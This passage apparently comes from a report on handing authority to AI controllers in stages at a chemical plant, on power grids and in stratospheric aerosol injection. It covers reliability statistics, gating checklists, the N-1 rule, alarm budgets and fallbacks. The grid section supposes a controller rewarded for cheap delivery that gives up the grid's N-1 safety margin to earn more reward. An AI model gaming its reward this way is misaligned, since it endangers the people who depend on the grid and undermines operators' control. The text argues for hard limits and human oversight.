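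IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sets much stricter targets. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions such as automatic shutdown. For functions that work continuously or often, each level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Clean running needed to show it with 95% confidence |
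|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

The Yokkaichi AI is not a safety function, so it doesn't have to meet any of these levels. The comparison shows what would be required to rely on the AI as one. A single dangerous failure during that time would raise the operating time required for SIL 1 from 34 years to 54.

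Even these figures are too favorable to the AI, because they include shutdowns, when it controlled nothing, and count a calm night the same as a sudden storm. If the column faces ten difficult situations a year, four years provide only 40 tests. With no failures in 40, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 7% per difficult situation. But most failures of a level controller would spoil product without endangering anyone, so the rate of dangerous failures may be far below that bound, though the record isn't enough to estimate how far.

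Makers of safety equipment also avoid a 34-year wait, by using failure data from thousands of identical parts, testing valves and sensors regularly, and following strict rules for writing and checking software. These methods are hard to apply to a learned controller. Each plant's AI learns from its own simulator, so trouble-free hours at Fadhili are little evidence of how the AI at Yokkaichi will perform. Engineers also can't check what the AI has learned line by line.

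The council's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) reflects this difficulty by limiting machine-learning components to SIL 1, and then only if they also conform to IEC 61508. If an assessment finds that a component would need SIL 2 or higher, the plant has to redesign the system so that other equipment provides more of the protection. Yokogawa's Keiichiro Kobuchi and JSR's Masataka Masutani, who set up the Yokkaichi project, had worked together on the committee behind the guidelines, so they knew the subject well but were not independent judges of how well the rules suited their own project.

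### Why the AI should never be the only barrier

Sakura said the project's key principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", and the arithmetic supports him. If the AI runs for four years without putting the column in a dangerous state, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 times a year. An independent interlock rated SIL 2 fails fewer than 1 in 100 times when the plant needs it, so even at that rate, the two together would allow an accident less than once in 130 years. Showing that the AI could achieve this alone would take about 400 years of running without a dangerous state.

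The calculation is valid only if the barriers fail independently, which is why safety systems have their own instruments. At Texas City, the level instrument showed the liquid falling while the column was filling, and a separate high-level alarm didn't sound. An AI reading that instrument would probably have let the column keep filling. If the interlock had used the same reading, it would have failed at the same time, and the two barriers would have given little more protection than one.

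An AI can also make accidents more likely without giving a command outside its limits. Suppose a plant needs an interlock to act once in ten years, and the interlock fails 1 time in 100, so an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If the AI saves steam by running closer to the interlock's trip point, and the interlock then has to act every year, the accident rate rises to about once in 100 years. The plant should count how often its interlocks trip and its alarms go off before and after the AI takes over. An increase is a reason to narrow the AI's limits, even if there hasn't been an accident.

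### When a change resets the evidence

A clean record applies to a particular model in a particular plant. According to Yokogawa, a new and more stable version of the AI started work at Yokkaichi in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown, so the earlier version ran the 840 hours. Yokogawa also reported in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns or define "the same model" differently. A reviewer would need version numbers and dates to know how many hours of operation count as evidence for the model now in use.

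There is no standard formula for how much old evidence to keep. Suppose a retrained model has run for 840 clean hours and its predecessor for 35,000. If none of the old record counts, the upper bound returns to 3.6 per 1,000 hours. If engineers count each old hour as a tenth of an hour, the total is 4,340 hours and the bound is about 0.7 per 1,000. Choosing a tenth is a judgement that engineers should have to defend, for example by running both versions on the same records and studying every case where their outputs differ. These differences matter more than the average agreement, because retraining may have changed the AI's behaviour only in rare conditions.

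Changing the feedstock can have the same effect as changing the model. The column has handled daily variation in its feed, but a new supplier's mixture could fall outside the range covered by the simulator and the records. According to the council's guidelines, product switches, maintenance and new data can all reduce an AI's quality. The guidelines recommend that plants decide in advance when to update a model and how to test the update.

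Chemical plants already have a procedure for changes such as giving an AI controller live control, called management of change. The US process safety rule, for example, requires a written review before a plant changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, unless it is replacing a part with an equivalent one. The review covers the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who authorises it. The plant must also train affected staff before the change takes effect.

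A retrained model should never count as an equivalent part, even if it has the same name and runs on the same computer. The plant should also apply the procedure to a new reward function, wider limits, a replaced sensor or an altered interlock. The model should stay fixed between reviews, because if it kept learning on the live plant, nobody could tell which version the record described.

Staff at Yokkaichi are relaxed about trying new versions of the AI controller because they can go straight back to the current one. This works well as long as the plant hasn't changed. If engineers have replaced a valve since the old version last ran, its past performance is no longer a reliable guide, and conventional control is the safer fallback.

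### Hazards that no rollback reaches

The staff also want to use the AI in the next part of the plant, where butadiene becomes rubber. They expect this to be difficult, and it is also more dangerous because polymerisation gives off heat. Suppose a reactor's cooling has failed and its temperature is rising by 1 °C a minute, a rate that doubles with every 10 °C of warming. The first 10 degrees take about 7 minutes, the next 10 under 4 and the next 10 under 2. In this simple model, the reaction is out of control within 15 minutes, which is the interval between valve adjustments on the butadiene column. Switching to the fallback controller after that would not help, because it would depend on the same failed cooling system.

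A toxic release can't be reversed, because closing a valve stops the leak but doesn't recover what has already escaped. Hydrogen sulphide, which the Fadhili unit removes from natural gas, can kill within minutes at a concentration of 0.1%. If a pipe leaks 2 kilograms of toxic gas a second, and it takes 90 seconds to detect the leak and close the valve, 180 kilograms escape.

With these hazards, it is too late to recover once the reaction runs away or the pipe leaks, so the AI should keep the process well short of that point. Fast shut-off valves, pressure relief and chemicals that stop a reaction must work without the AI. This rule should stay in place at every stage, even after the AI has performed well, because a process that has never come close to a runaway provides almost no evidence about how the AI would behave in one.

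### A checklist for each gate

The table combines the practice at Yokkaichi with the precautions above. Before each stage starts, the plant should add its own numbers and name the person who can refuse to proceed.

| Gate | Entry evidence | Authority granted | Stop condition | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start training | A hazard study of the worst error; proof that conventional control falls short; records that include past upsets | None outside the simulator | The simulator can't reproduce past upsets | Improve the simulator or choose another task |
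| Start advisory mode | Stable control on a year of records; actions that engineers can explain; a clear benefit | Recommendations only | An unsafe recommendation, or more rejections than the agreed share | Operators ignore the advice; engineers retrain the model |
| Close the loop for a trial | Months of advice in varied conditions; a review of every rejection; live tests of interlocks and the off-switch | A few valves, with narrow limits, extra staff and an end date | An interlock trip, unfamiliar conditions or an operator's doubt | Conventional control at once, then advisory mode |
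| Start routine use | Success in every season; no rise in alarms or interlock trips | The same valves, with normal staffing | As in the trial, plus a steady decline in performance | The last approved version if the plant is unchanged; otherwise conventional control |
| Restart after a change | A management-of-change review; a comparison of old and new versions | Advisory mode or narrow limits for a fixed period | As in the trial | As in routine use |
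| Add another section | Tests of all agents together, and with each one switched off | Advisory mode in the new section only | Instability in any section | Conventional control in the new section, then in the others if needed |

The longest stages are also the easiest to skip, and AI control is getting easier to buy. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). A plant that already has the software can start sooner, but it will still need months of the AI advising operators and a full year of weather to gather the evidence that Yokkaichi had.

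## Giving AI authority over a power grid in steps

A chemical company can give an AI controller one distillation column and leave the rest of the plant alone, but no part of a power grid is that separate. Large generators across a connected grid turn in step, so the whole grid shares one frequency: 50 hertz (cycles a second) in Europe and 60 in North America. If an AI controller in one region mistakenly cuts generation by 500 MW, the frequency drops slightly everywhere, and power stations hundreds of kilometres away automatically raise their output.

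If the AI runs a twentieth of the grid, the other nineteen-twentieths absorb its errors, which makes a small trial look safer than a large one would be. If the AI later runs half the grid and makes the same error in every region it controls, the error is ten times as large, and only about half as much conventional control is left to absorb it.

Switching lines also has distant effects. Electricity takes every available path, so when an operator disconnects a line, its power moves onto others, some of them in neighbouring companies' networks. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, contrast the network-wide influence of switching with the more local effects of changing generation or demand. Switching uses breakers that the grid already has, so it could be one of the cheapest ways to benefit from AI, but it is also among the hardest to confine to a trial area.

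### The N-1 rule

Grid operators already keep failures recoverable by following the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after it loses any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator.

Suppose three identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, supply a city. When they carry 240 MW in total, each carries 80 MW and operators see no overload. But if one line fails, the other two must carry 120 MW each. Unless someone reduces the flow, they overheat and disconnect, and the city loses its supply. The secure limit is 200 MW, because after one failure the remaining two lines would each carry 100 MW. For n identical lines with rating R, the limit is (n − 1) × R.

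The N-1 rule gives operators time to respond when a line fails. If one line fails while the three together are carrying 200 MW, losing a second would put all 200 MW on the last. Operators therefore reduce the total flow to 100 MW or find another route for the power, typically within half an hour.

A controller rewarded only for cheap delivery would use up that margin. Suppose the lines bring in power that costs $25 less per megawatt-hour than local generation. Carrying 240 MW instead of 200 saves $1,000 an hour, or about $8.8 million a year. If a line fails once in five years and the resulting blackout costs $20 million, the average loss is only $4 million a year, so breaking the N-1 rule would increase the controller's reward. A designer could add a penalty for blackouts, but would have to know how much harm they do, including to people who lose heating or medical equipment. It is safer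 to make N-1 a hard limit that a separate program checks before any command goes out.

Operators could arguably use some of the margin. Lines heat up slowly, so they can often carry 120% of their rating for several minutes. If an AI could reliably reroute 40 MW in that time after one line fails, the three lines could safely carry 240 MW. Han and colleagues describe this kind of switching to restore security after a failure. But the grid's safety would then depend on the AI, and a fault in it could turn an ordinary line failure into a blackout. At a minimum, operators would have to return to 200 MW whenever the AI was off.

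### One model in many places

The N-1 rule works because most equipment fails separately. Suppose 200 substations each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a control error on a given day. If the errors are independent, two particular substations fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if all 200 run the same model, conditions that expose a flaw in it can make them all fail on the same day.

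A much simpler rule caused a similar problem in Germany, which once required small solar installations to disconnect whenever the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Disconnecting one installation made no difference, but as solar power grew, disconnecting them all at once could have removed far more than the 3,000 MW that continental Europe's reserves are meant to cover. Germany had to modify hundreds of thousands of installations.

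China's State Grid has deployed its Guangming AI model at its headquarters and 27 provincial-level subsidiaries, with uses that include grid operation, according to CRI (2025). Using one model makes updates and training easier, but dispatchers in many provinces could get the same bad advice during the same storm because of a single flaw.

Engineers can apply the N-1 rule to software by counting all sites that run the same model as one element. If each site can change its output by at most 20 MW and the grid can survive a sudden change of 1,000 MW, no more than 50 sites should run that model in closed loop. Using several different models raises the limit only if they don't share a flaw, and they may share one if engineers trained them all on the same simulator. Updates should reach a few sites first, with enough time between batches for a fault to show.

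### Learning to Run a Power Network

Most research on AI control of transmission grids uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. It was the basis of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions held from 2019 to 2023. At each five-minute step, an agent sees the state of a test grid and can disconnect or reconnect lines, change generation, or rearrange the connections inside a substation. Lines and generators connect to metal bars in the substation, and moving a line from one bar to another changes the paths the current can take.

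The simulator disconnects overloaded lines and includes some other real constraints. Equipment needs a rest between operations, and the agent can rearrange only one substation per step. The run ends if any customer loses supply. The score mainly reflects the cost of running the grid, including energy losses, changes to generation and blackouts.

Agents have improved greatly on the smallest grid, which has 14 substations. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) measured the average share of a 28-day run that each agent survived. An agent that did nothing survived 10.5% of the run, and a strong conventional learner survived 91.8%. Their best agent, which searches through possible sequences of actions as the game-playing program AlphaZero does, reached 98.4%. If its failures are spread evenly across the run, it would still have about one blackout every two and a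 half years, on a grid far smaller than a real one.

Surviving is also a weaker standard than being secure. Zetto and colleagues got their best result from a reward based only on whether the grid survived, and more complicated rewards did worse. Such a reward does not directly encourage an agent to keep a margin for a failure that hasn't happened. The three lines carrying 240 MW would count as a success until one failed. A utility choosing between agents should also compare what share of the time each one kept the grid N-1 secure.

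Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network on the 14-substation grid, then trained a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate it. The decision tree completed 59 of 100 three-week runs, compared with 37 for the neural network and 3 for doing nothing. In one of the runs it completed, however, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows this, but it could be dangerous on a real grid, where heat might already have weakened the line or the line might be hanging close to a tree.

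Engineers can read the tree, which would help utilities that can't reconstruct why an AI acted, a problem an expert described to Wilden. But the tree doesn't explain the network's decisions, because it relied mainly on how substations were connected, while the network relied on how heavily lines were loaded. A utility that wants a controller it can inspect therefore has to deploy the tree instead of the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds would do so only with hard limits on the tree's actions, checks for possible failures and a conservative fallback.

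Larger tests are less encouraging. *RL2Grid* (2025) presents benchmark tasks designed with grid operators, including safety constraints based on the operators' experience. It concludes that existing methods struggle with long-term goals and hard physical limits.

### A limited allowance of attention

Even a good agent will meet situations it can't handle, so it needs to warn operators in time. They stop listening if it warns too often, but if it almost never warns, they lose track of the grid and can't take over when they have to. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, built this problem into that year's competition, which attracted 100 participants.

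The agent ran the grid itself but could send an alarm naming one of three areas where it expected trouble. Each alarm used 1 unit of an attention allowance. In every five-minute step without an alarm, the allowance grew by about 0.005 units, or 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent could send three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait 16 hours for a fourth. In a week it could send at most 13. The allowance limited demands on people's time with the same kind of refilling budget that can limit a dam's releases.

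An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. Later than that, an operator would have no time to study the problem, and earlier alarms were too vague. The published scores fit this formula, where L is the warning time in minutes:

alarm score = 100 × (1 − ((L − 35)/25)²) × F

F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and two-thirds if it didn't. An alarm in the right area 35 minutes before a blackout scored 100, and one 20 minutes before scored 64. An agent that avoided a blackout also scored 100, while one that let the grid fail without a useful alarm scored −200. The alarm score counted for 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid counted for the other 70%.

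To make the test harder, a simulated opponent disconnected one line about once a day and kept it out for two to eight hours. It was more likely to target heavily loaded lines. Each agent ran the grid for 24 separate weeks.

| Result | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a useful warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Useful warnings that named the right area | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
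| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little allowance for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The third row follows from the individual scores. One correct area in nine is worse than the average from random guessing. The winner also sent roughly 80 alarms to give useful warning of five blackouts, although some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that it then avoided. An operator who got an alarm every day and a half, with about one in 16 coming before a blackout, might well start to ignore them.

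Failures become harder to warn of as the controller gets better, so operators may get less warning from a controller that fails less often. Marot and colleagues tested a simple alarm rule in 24 month-long scenarios. The rule gave useful warnings in 14 of them when paired with an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 when paired with an agent that simulated and chose corrective actions. Checking what would happen if another line failed raised these figures to 21 and 13. The passive agent failed for obvious reasons, while the capable one solved the easy problems and failed on complicated ones that the rule didn't recognise.

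The competition modelled the operator as a number, and alarms had no effect in the simulation, so the results can't show whether a person with 35 minutes' notice would have prevented a blackout. A utility would have to test that with its own staff in a training simulator. It should also change the rule that an agent with no alarm allowance left couldn't raise an alarm even if it predicted a blackout. In a real control room, operators should take back control when the allowance runs out, because an AI that keeps raising alarms isn't ready to run the grid.

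### From research to the control room

State Grid's subsidiary in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China, took an early step in 2020. According to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, a prototype in the control centre exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes and calculated voltage adjustments in under 20 milliseconds. The tests used snapshots of the real grid, so they indicate what the AI would have done, and the results include no case of it commanding equipment.

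*Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied the same task in simulation, with 10,433 snapshots from Jiangsu. On 1,000 test cases, the reinforcement learning agent fixed all but 22 in one step. Trying random settings took about 12 steps on average but left only 13 unsolved, so the agent missed some cases that had a solution. The researchers split the snapshots between training and testing at random, so snapshots taken minutes apart could appear in both sets. This makes the test easier than one on data from a new season.

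Operators also need to know how an AI performs when the network itself changes. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) reported that agents trained to rearrange the network struggled when lines were disconnected. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, got a much better result for voltage control, using a detailed model from ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states. They trained their agent with 20 outages of one or two elements, then tested it on 10 new outages in 5,000 scenarios. It corrected the voltage in one step every time.

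That is good evidence that a learned controller can cope with some changes it hasn't seen. But the 5,000 scenarios contained only ten different outages, and the simplified model has about 3,400 lines and transformers, or 5.8 million possible pairs. Even if the researchers had chosen the ten at random and the agent had handled them all, the share of outages it can't handle could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The study was also entirely offline, so the AI neither advised nor acted. The simulator calculates the state the grid settles into, so it would miss generators disconnecting one after another within seconds, as happened in the Iberian blackout.

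Shi and colleagues also tried something close to an impact penalty. On a 200-node model, they rewarded the agent for not moving tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage. Without this reward, the agent moved all 17 tap changers in 2,605 of 10,000 tests. As the reward grew, it moved fewer and still corrected the voltage. This reduces wear on equipment, but the agent would lose less reward for one dangerous adjustment than for ten harmless ones.

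A European transmission operator's control room uses GridOptions, a tool that only advises. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, explain that a choice of plans makes operators less likely to accept or dismiss the AI's advice without thinking. The tool still can't give a measure of its uncertainty. The researchers would give such tools more authority only after the advisory version has proved reliable, robust and understandable.

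American projects also aim to support people. The Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science, includes a platform for grid operators. PNNL (2026), one of the laboratories involved, says that developers will train it on control data and past disturbances, and operators will then test it. *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid* (Medeiros Coad, 2026) describes plans to calculate quickly what would happen if a storm knocked out several grid elements at once. A grid-planning project led by Brookhaven Lab aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. At that speed, a computer could check all 5.8 million pairs of outages in the New England model in about eight minutes. DOE, the US energy department, hopes that AI will make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster. Faster analysis would help human operators as much as it would help an automatic controller,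 and they could use it without giving the AI any authority.

In China, dispatchers in the city of Pinghu tried Qihang, a model that helps them find information and make decisions. One told China Daily (2025) that it cut the time spent finding information by 30%, and the local power company is extending its use. AI has more authority in some virtual power plants, which are groups of batteries and flexible customers that an operator runs together. Dialogue Earth reports that AI dispatches power from data centres' storage in Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong, and that the programmes should cut peak demand by 3.5 gigawatts in 2026. A single battery is a sensible place to start with closed-loop control, but all of them together are as large as several power stations, so the limit on sites that share a model matters here too.

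### When advice is too slow

Keeping AI in advisory mode is also risky because some emergencies end before anyone can read a recommendation. Spain's operators had 78 seconds. An assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) can suggest actions in under three seconds, but the operator still has to understand them and confirm one. By Marot and colleagues' standard, a warning that comes less than ten minutes ahead is too late.

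Human operators can sometimes act fast enough to prevent a complete blackout. In February 2021, the frequency of the Texas grid stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and after nine minutes generators would have started to disconnect. Operators prevented a complete blackout by ordering utilities to cut off customers. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) argues against full autonomy for a system this large and critical, even though ageing equipment and uncertain supply are making the operators' job harder.

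A rough calculation shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. Suppose an emergency that only a fast AI could stop occurs once every ten years, and the AI would succeed 80% of the time. It would then prevent 0.08 blackouts a year, so automation helps only if the AI causes fewer than that by mistake. It would take about 37 years without an AI-caused blackout to show this with 95% confidence. A utility that waited that long would expect about three blackouts that the AI would have prevented.

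It makes sense to separate the AI's planning from the emergency action. The AI can work out in advance what to do if a particular line fails, such as connecting two shunt reactors to hold the voltage down. A separate simulator checks the plan and an operator approves it. If the line fails, simple fixed logic carries out the plan within a second. Grids already use automatic schemes like this, and AI could keep many more of them up to date. These schemes cover only emergencies that someone has thought to simulate, so operators also need larger margins for the rest. Where the AI has to choose an action in the moment, engineers should limit it to actions that the grid would survive even if the choice were wrong.

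### A ladder of authority

The first step is shadow running, in which the AI reads live data and records what it would do, but nobody acts on its proposals. This costs little and endangers nobody, but real failures are rare. If a region has 20 serious line or generator failures a year, a year without a bad proposal is still consistent with the AI handling up to about 15% of such failures badly. Engineers should therefore also test the AI on recorded and simulated disturbances.

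| Step | What the AI may do | Evidence needed for the next step | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Record proposals | Every season; real failures and replays of past ones; no proposal that breaks N-1 | Any unsafe proposal that engineers can't explain |
| Advice | Offer several plans that a separate program has checked; warn when unsure | A review of rejected plans; a count of useful and useless warnings; drills in which operators take over | Operators accept plans without checking, or ignore warnings |
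| Closed loop on small devices | Adjust batteries or tap changers within fixed limits | A simulation in which every device makes its worst permitted move at once; live tests of the off-switch | Growing use of reserves, or devices that work against each other |
| One region | Switch lines after an independent N-1 check, with a pause after each action | Good handling of real failures; data from neighbouring operators that show no added strain | Any loss of N-1 security that the AI caused |
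| More regions | The same, with a cap on sites that share a model | A fresh review for each region and each new version | The same fault at two sites |

Progressing from giving advice to controlling small devices is the most useful step for the AI to take early, because it provides evidence about closed-loop control while the grid can still absorb every error. Letting the AI switch lines requires far more caution, since a single action can affect several regions. A regulator may ask for further evidence at either step.

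From the third step on, operators should treat the sudden loss of the AI as a failure the grid has to survive. If the AI is controlling 800 MW of batteries when its data link fails, those batteries need a safe default setting and the grid needs enough reserve to cover the change. Operators can test this by switching the AI off without warning on a mild day, first at one site and then across a region. If they can no longer run the grid without it, they have given it more authority than the evidence supports.

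## Staging a climate intervention that cannot be fully tested in advance

A power company can try an AI controller on one battery before trusting it with a region. Cooling the climate with particles in the stratosphere allows no such local trial, because winds spread the particles around the globe. A release small enough to be harmless also shows almost nothing about how the climate would respond to a large one.

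Stratospheric aerosol injection would imitate a big volcanic eruption, such as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where the gas would turn into tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*, estimate that reflecting about 1% of sunlight would offset the heat trapped by the greenhouse gases added since 1850. They have a stake in this because they work for Stardust, a company developing such a system.

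No large-scale programme exists, and AI control of one is only a proposal.

### How simulated programmes steer the cooling

In climate simulations, a conventional feedback algorithm usually determines how much to inject. Kravitz and colleagues published it in 2017, and *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (Brody, Visioni and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The simulated injections are at 15° and 30° north and south, about 21.5 kilometres up. At the end of each year, the algorithm compares three measures of surface temperature with their targets and sets the four injection rates for the following year.

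Each measure is a weighted average of temperature over all latitudes. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (Cavraro, 2024) gives the weights, with ψ as latitude.

| Measure | Weight | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| T₀ | 1 | The global average |
| T₁ | sin ψ | The difference between the northern and southern hemispheres |
| T₂ | ½(3 sin²ψ − 1) | The difference between the equator and the poles |

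T₁ is included because cooling one hemisphere more than the other moves the tropical rain belt. T₂ is included to avoid overcooling the tropics while the poles stay too warm.

Like a PID loop, the algorithm corrects for both present and accumulated error. Correcting for accumulated error lets it work even with a poor model. Suppose the planet is 0.3 °C too warm, and each year the controller raises the injection rate by 5 million tonnes a year for every degree of remaining error. If a million tonnes a year cools the planet by 0.17 °C, the error falls below 0.05 °C in one year. If it cools the planet by only 0.07 °C, this takes five years. The controller isn't given the cooling per tonne in either case, but it settles at about 1.8 million tonnes a year in the first and 4.3 million in the second.

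This example leaves out the slow response of the ocean and natural variation in the climate. A year that is 0.1 °C too warm because of ordinary weather would lead the same controller to add half a million tonnes. Engineers can make the controller respond more gently, but then it takes longer to correct a real error.

### Proposals for learned control

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed replacing the four injection rates with 73, one for each latitude band of a climate model. Once a year, an agent would choose one of ten injection levels for each band, which gives 10⁷³ combinations. The climate model takes about 15 hours to simulate a year, so simulating a million years of trial and error would take about 1,700 years on one processor. They therefore planned to train a neural network that imitates the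 model and runs in milliseconds, let the agent learn from that network, and check the resulting policy in full climate models. The paper reports early work on the network but no trained controller.

Their suggested reward depends on the worst-affected place:

r = −max (α_P |ΔP| + α_T |ΔT|)

ΔP and ΔT are the changes in local rainfall and temperature from pre-industrial averages, the two α values set their relative importance, and the maximum is over every point on the map. Using the maximum protects regions whose changes a global average would hide. But the model's map has 7,008 points, and in any single year the largest change may come more from chance weather than from the agent. Training episodes also last only ten years, so an agent that left behind a dangerous amount of hidden warming at the end would lose no reward for what happened afterwards.

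The survey *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) suggested that reinforcement learning could help decide where and when to release aerosols. It quoted MacMartin and Kravitz, two specialists in the field, who called deployment "one of the most critical engineering design and control challenges ever considered".

Research since then has used only simulations. Quan and colleagues published a reinforcement learning study of solar geoengineering in 2025. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, instead used a climate model that can calculate how a small change in each control would alter the result. They warmed the model's oceans by 4 °C, then let a program cool five bands of ocean, adjusting the cooling every eight simulated days. The program removed 92% of the resulting warming over land and kept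 that warming down for two years. Constant cooling, set to the program's average for each band, did about equally well, so the frequent adjustments added little.

The program cooled the sea surface directly, which avoids the uncertainties about aerosols. Dubey and colleagues call it a demonstration of a method and say it is not ready to deploy. They cite earlier research in which the same objectives led to very different injection strategies in two versions of one climate model. A controller trained on either version could therefore choose the wrong strategy for the real climate.

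### Reflective's roadmap

In September 2026, the research organisation Reflective published a plan for gathering evidence in stages, modelled on clinical trials. It covers 45 research activities and does not propose AI control. The times and costs in the table come from Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*.

| Phase | What it would find out | Sulphur dioxide released | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
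| 0 | What models, laboratories and existing observations can show | None | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
| 1 | How particles form and grow | About 10 tonnes at a time | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
| 2 | How particles spread and how long they stay up | About 25,000 tonnes in a season | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion |
| 3 | Whether real cooling matches predictions | Enough to cool the planet | Ongoing | Not estimated |

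If researchers ran everything they could in parallel, they would reach the gate before Phase 3 after 10 to 22 years, between 2036 and 2048.

*A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026), which announced the roadmap, puts the total Phase 1 release at roughly 10 tonnes. But Reflective's detailed plan has at least two seasons with one or two 10-tonne releases in each, or at least 20 tonnes in total. Both amounts are tiny, since 10 tonnes is less than 2% of what aviation emits in a day and would change the global temperature by at most 0.00001 °C.

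Phase 2 is a different kind of experiment. Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* describes daily flights that would release about 250 tonnes a day for around 100 days. The 2024 Ruang eruption released about 12 times that total without a measurable effect on the climate. But the aircraft and ground equipment would be close to what a real programme needs, and Reflective acknowledges that going ahead would probably mean deployment was under serious consideration. By then, companies and agencies with expensive equipment would also have a reason to want the next phase.

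#### How much the experiments would settle

Phases 1 and 2 would mainly improve the estimate of how much a given amount of sulphur dioxide cools the planet. Reflective's *Building a field-wide plan for technical SAI research* gives a range across models of 0.07 to 0.17 °C of cooling for each million tonnes a year. Cooling the planet by 0.5 °C would therefore take between 2.9 and 7.1 million tonnes a year.

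Four recent models seemed to agree much better, at 0.10 to 0.12 °C. Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty* explains that this agreement is probably luck. The models that produced the most haze per tonne also produced the least cooling from a given amount of haze, and these differences have little physical reason to cancel out. The wider range comes from treating the two quantities as independent.

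Reflective estimates that Phase 1 could cut the uncertainty by about 25%, and that the total cut could reach two-thirds by the end of Phase 2. It got the first figure by multiplying two other estimates. Differences in particle size account for about 40% of the variation between models, and the experiment might resolve 60% of that, which gives 24%. The 60% includes a subjective guess that a month of measurements would resolve half of what is unknown about the larger particles. If the measurements resolved none of it, Phase 1 would cut the uncertainty by 8%.

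The two figures also use different scales. The 24% is a share of the variance, and cutting the variance by 24% narrows the spread by only about 13%. The two-thirds refers to the spread itself and is an upper bound from three models. Phase 1 therefore contributes less relative to Phase 2 than it appears to from the published figures. Even a perfect Phase 2 would leave uncertain how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of dimming.

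#### Who would judge the gates

At the roadmap's gates before Phases 2 and 3, reviewers would weigh all the evidence against criteria set in advance. Reflective rates each open question by how uncertain it is and how much it matters to the decision. Under its proposed tests, Phase 2 could not begin while any question was rated high priority, and Phase 3 could not begin until every remaining question was rated low. Gruener adds three conditions: predictions have become meaningfully tighter, they show at least one scenario that would reduce climate risk, and the next phase would answer questions that still matter and has the systems in place to be carried out responsibly. If any condition fails, researchers repeat the work or the programme stops.

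Gruener says that Reflective will not decide whether a gate has been met, and that independent stakeholders should agree on the final criteria and the process for judging them. Nobody has yet named those stakeholders. Reflective maintains the ratings its proposed tests rely on and, according to its scientific advisory board's 2025 report, has been designing an outdoor experiment, so an independent panel would need to make its own ratings.

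Gruener also mentions no gate before Phase 1, the first outdoor release. The risk from releasing 10 tonnes is negligible, but public opposition often starts with the first release. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that publicly visible experiments have met strong resistance and that organisers have cancelled some of them, while similar work has advanced in less visible settings. A gate before Phase 1 would at least create a decision that the public could take part in.

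### How long the climate's response takes to show

Phases 1 and 2 would test particles. Under the model range above, even releasing 25,000 tonnes every year would eventually cool the planet by no more than about 0.004 °C, far too little to detect. Only Phase 3 can provide evidence about the climate, and it would do so slowly.

Suppose a programme adds 0.02 °C of cooling each year, and natural variation moves the global average up or down by about σ = 0.1 °C a year, independently from one year to the next. The standard error of a trend fitted to n yearly values is

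σ × √(12 / (n³ − n))

A common test requires the trend to be at least twice its standard error. For a trend of 0.02 °C a year, n³ − n must be at least 1,200, where n is the number of years of data. Ten years give 990 and eleven give 1,320, so the test needs about 11 years. By then, the programme is masking about 0.2 °C of warming.

| Cooling added each year | Years until detection | Warming masked by then |
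|---|---|---|
| 0.01 °C | 17 | 0.16 °C |
| 0.02 °C | 11 | 0.20 °C |
| 0.04 °C | 7 | 0.24 °C |

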